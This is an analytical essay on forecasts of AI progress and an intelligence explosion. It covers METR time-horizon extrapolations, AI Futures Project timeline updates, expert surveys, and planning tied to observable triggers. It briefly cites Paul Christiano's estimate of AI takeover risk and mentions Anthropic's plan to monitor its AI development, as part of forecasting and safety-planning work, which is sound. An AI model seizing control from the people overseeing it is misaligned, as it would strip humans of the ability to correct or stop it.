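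The parts of the overall grade differ widely. According to a discussion at Second Thoughts, the speed-up of AI research by AI was only 17% of what was predicted, while the revenue of leading AI companies was at 80% and later overtook the forecast. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction made up much of the rest of the grade. The research speed-up matters most for an intelligence explosion, because the later events in the story depend on AI doing more and more of the research.

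The scenario also put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it. Readers in a discussion at the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, quoted a real lead among American companies of about zero to two months.

### How the dates moved

In December 2025 the group replaced its forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point, so the work needed to get there would take longer.

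In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The update also put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months.

By August the group was uneasy about relying on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, measured as the speed-up minus one. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. Doubling the gain to 1 means they work twice as fast, and doubling it again to 2 means they work three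 times as fast. The new method brought their forecast dates forward only slightly.

The largest change in forecasts came on 10 November 2026, a few days after METR's study of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Once it does, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance that it would arrive before 2029 at 50%. According to Zvi, Lifland's median forecast moved from about 2030 to 2027.

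METR's figures implied that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than a year earlier, at the end of 2025, this had been the part of the scenario where reality was furthest behind. Nobody can measure AI's contribution to research directly, so both figures are estimates. Either the contribution grew extremely fast in between, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

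In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulated histories that matched the November figure. In those, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median date was later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower growth than in a typical history that matched only the November figure. But such an unlikely result is also a reason to doubt the model. They looked for what had gone wrong with it and reached no firm conclusion.

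They also tried several simpler extrapolations, and most gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the inputs describe one company over about a year. If Anthropic's progress in 2026 owed a lot to a single good training method, all the extrapolations would give dates that are too early.

Forecasters can reasonably change their forecasts. If their dates always moved in the same direction, they would be making a mistake that others could correct for, but this group moved its date later once and earlier three times. The size of the last change matters more, because a forecast that can move by three years in three months gives a poor idea of the date, however carefully the group worked it out.

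### Extrapolating the time horizon

Forecasts of AI progress have usually started from METR's time horizon. In May 2026, METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March, had a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. Going from 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes about 3.4 doublings.

The horizon doubled every 89 days in METR's fastest fitted trend and every 207 days in its trend for 2019 to 2025. The table shows how long the growth would take at each rate and how an error in the starting figure would change the result.

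| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Days at the fast rate | Days at the slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4.4 | about 390 | about 910 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | about 300 | about 700 |
| 32 hours | 2.4 | about 210 | about 490 |
| 40 hours | 2.1 | about 180 | about 430 |

The figure of 16 hours in March 2026 would grow to a working month in January 2027 at the fast rate and in February 2028 at the slow rate. The choice of rate matters more than the starting figure, and a short run of early data can't show which rate will last.

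The starting figure was uncertain because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the data, and its position depends on the assumed shape of the curve and a few results. For this reason, METR called values above 16 hours unreliable.

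METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports the new measurements and warns that such abilities are becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This figure is third-hand, but it fits the earlier one reasonably well. Growth from 16 hours in March to 40 hours in September, when Astra came out, would mean a doubling time of about 130 days. A working month is about two doublings from 40 hours, so models would reach it between March and November 2027.

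In the new tests, models also did poorly on some kinds of work that time horizons don't measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can't mark work like this, and it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

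In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI found a similar gap in ordinary office work. She gave tasks from Epoch's own work to six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues most directly against these extrapolations in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the curves imply. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks AI could do inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, while METR's estimate of the speed-up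 covers only Anthropic. Naam and METR could both be right if the companies differ, or if faster progress on checkable tasks has so far brought little progress on the rest of a researcher's work. In either case, a time horizon of one working month wouldn't show that a model could replace a researcher for a month.

### The September 2026 warning

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a joint paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

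Mid-2028 is a fairly cautious date by the standards of METR's curve. Three working months are about 500 hours, or 3.6 doublings from a horizon of 40 hours. Starting from September 2026, the horizon would reach 500 hours in July 2027 at the fast rate and in September 2028 at the slow rate. Someone who expects real research to lag behind tests would want to allow some extra time.

According to *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), Hinton and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, one developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes weeks. They call an explosion far from certain, because it could be prevented by shortages of computing power, research tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns or slow training runs. Their case for acting now depends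 more on an explosion's likely speed than on its date, since "the window for action may close" once one has started.

The signatories include senior people at companies building these systems, who know things outsiders don't but also have an interest in how governments respond. Their agreement with critics such as Hinton makes the warning harder to dismiss as marketing, though it doesn't make the extrapolation more reliable.

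### Different events, different dates

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has given one of the shortest timelines to superintelligence. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He meant systems that are much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover within the year closer to 10% than 1%.

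At the other extreme, an expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting events, gave 2047. But the survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's date also assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. Its figures therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of that 80%. The institute has warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress, and the survey came before METR's study of Anthropic.

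Forecasts on the site Metaculus differ by about four years depending on how general AI is defined. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a "general" one. The weaker kind has to pass a set of tests that includes an old Atari game. The stronger kind also has to assemble a model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay it. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gives the February medians as February 2028 and July 2033. If those figures are right, within five months the forecast for the weaker kind moved six months later and the forecast for the stronger kind moved nine months earlier.

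Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, separates what AI can do from what people use it for. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He thinks it might then take another ten years before AI actually does half of that work. His forecast for when AI will transform office work could therefore be given as 2027, 2034 or the 2040s, depending on the event and the level of confidence meant.

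| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | AI far better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Metaculus | One system passes tests that include an Atari game | Median August 2028 |
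| Metaculus | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | Median October 2032 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034 |
| Expert panel | AI better than a top professional in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Some disagreement remains when people discuss the same event. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so their headline dates are more than a decade apart, but their probabilities for this one event differ by a factor of two or three. They disagree mainly about whether better software alone can keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of computers, which depends on whether r is above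 1.

Epoch AI describes another real disagreement, between Lifland and Erdil. Two forecasters can expect the same test scores and still predict very different dates if one of them thinks the tests are a poor measure of the ability to do real work, and more benchmark results won't resolve that disagreement.

Even after the forecast dates pass, the outcome may be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Christiano put the probability of superintelligence by November 2027 at 33%. Suppose a sceptic put it at 2%. If superintelligence has not arrived by then, the result will favour the sceptic by only about 1.5 to 1, because Christiano gave that outcome 67% and the sceptic gave it 98%. If it has arrived, the result will favour Christiano by about 17 to 1.

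Even forecasts that name a date can be hard to judge. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's March 2025 forecast that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics but can't yet do an Epoch employee's job. People who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether the forecast is coming true.

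### Planning without a date

People can often agree on a plan without agreeing on a probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of harm if an intelligence explosion came before 2029. Its expected benefit is $2 million at Erdil's probability of 20% and $5 million at Kokotajlo's 50%, so both should want it. If it would prevent only $3 million of harm, the expected benefit falls to $600,000 for Erdil and $1.5 million for Kokotajlo, so only Kokotajlo should want it. In their discussion, both agreed that even the lower probability calls for a serious plan.

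The economics writer Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, doubts that the debate is worth having. He argues that if an explosion is possible, halving the pace of progress would only delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and people could do little about it when it came. He is right that a slowdown wouldn't remove the danger, but two to five years is long enough to secure a data centre or pass a law, so the value of the delay depends on how people use it.

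In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological progress into a few years, bringing new weapons, new ways to seize power and hard questions about the rights of digital minds. They argue that people can't leave all of these problems to a superintelligence that reliably does what people want, because some will arise before it is available and the opportunity to act on others will close early. They suggest working on those problems first.

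Defences against engineered diseases are probably of the first kind, because AI might help someone make a disease before it can help everyone else stop one. An agreement on how to share resources in space could be of the second, since countries may find it easier to agree before they know who will get there first. The details of a tax system for a far richer economy can probably wait, because people could design it later with better advice. Sorting preparations this way requires a view about the order of events, which is easier to defend than a view about the year they will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider changing when and how people get superintelligent help, so that some problems of the first kind could wait too.

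Another way to avoid depending on a date is to tie each step to something people can observe. Anthropic has set such a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one year. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans, by then, to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. This way, the company doesn't have to take these steps too early if progress is slow, and nobody can use a forecast to put them off if it is fast.

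A trigger like this works only if people can tell when they have reached it, but METR's best estimate for Anthropic was about 2, and anything from 1.3 to 3 would be unsurprising. A company that waits until it is sure may cross the threshold long before it acts. Acting as soon as the plausible range includes the threshold would be safer, though it would cause some false alarms.

The trigger also has to come early enough for the company to respond. METR's investigation took 11 weeks, and at the fast rate a time horizon grows by about 80% in that time. If protecting a model against theft takes a year, a trigger that gives six months' warning comes too late, and the company should start the work now or choose an earlier trigger.

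Forecasters can help by predicting what would happen after a particular event. METR (2025) asked how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers at AI research tasks by 2027. Someone who thinks 2027 is far too early can still answer, and the answer would still be useful if AI reached that level a few years later.

Conditional questions are harder when the condition is something people choose to do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes a forecast of what will happen *if* a policy is adopted from a forecast of what the policy will *cause*. Companies are more likely to pause AI development when their systems have already done something alarming, so disasters might be more common after pauses even if every pause made a disaster less likely. A government deciding whether to order a pause needs a forecast of what the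 pause would cause.
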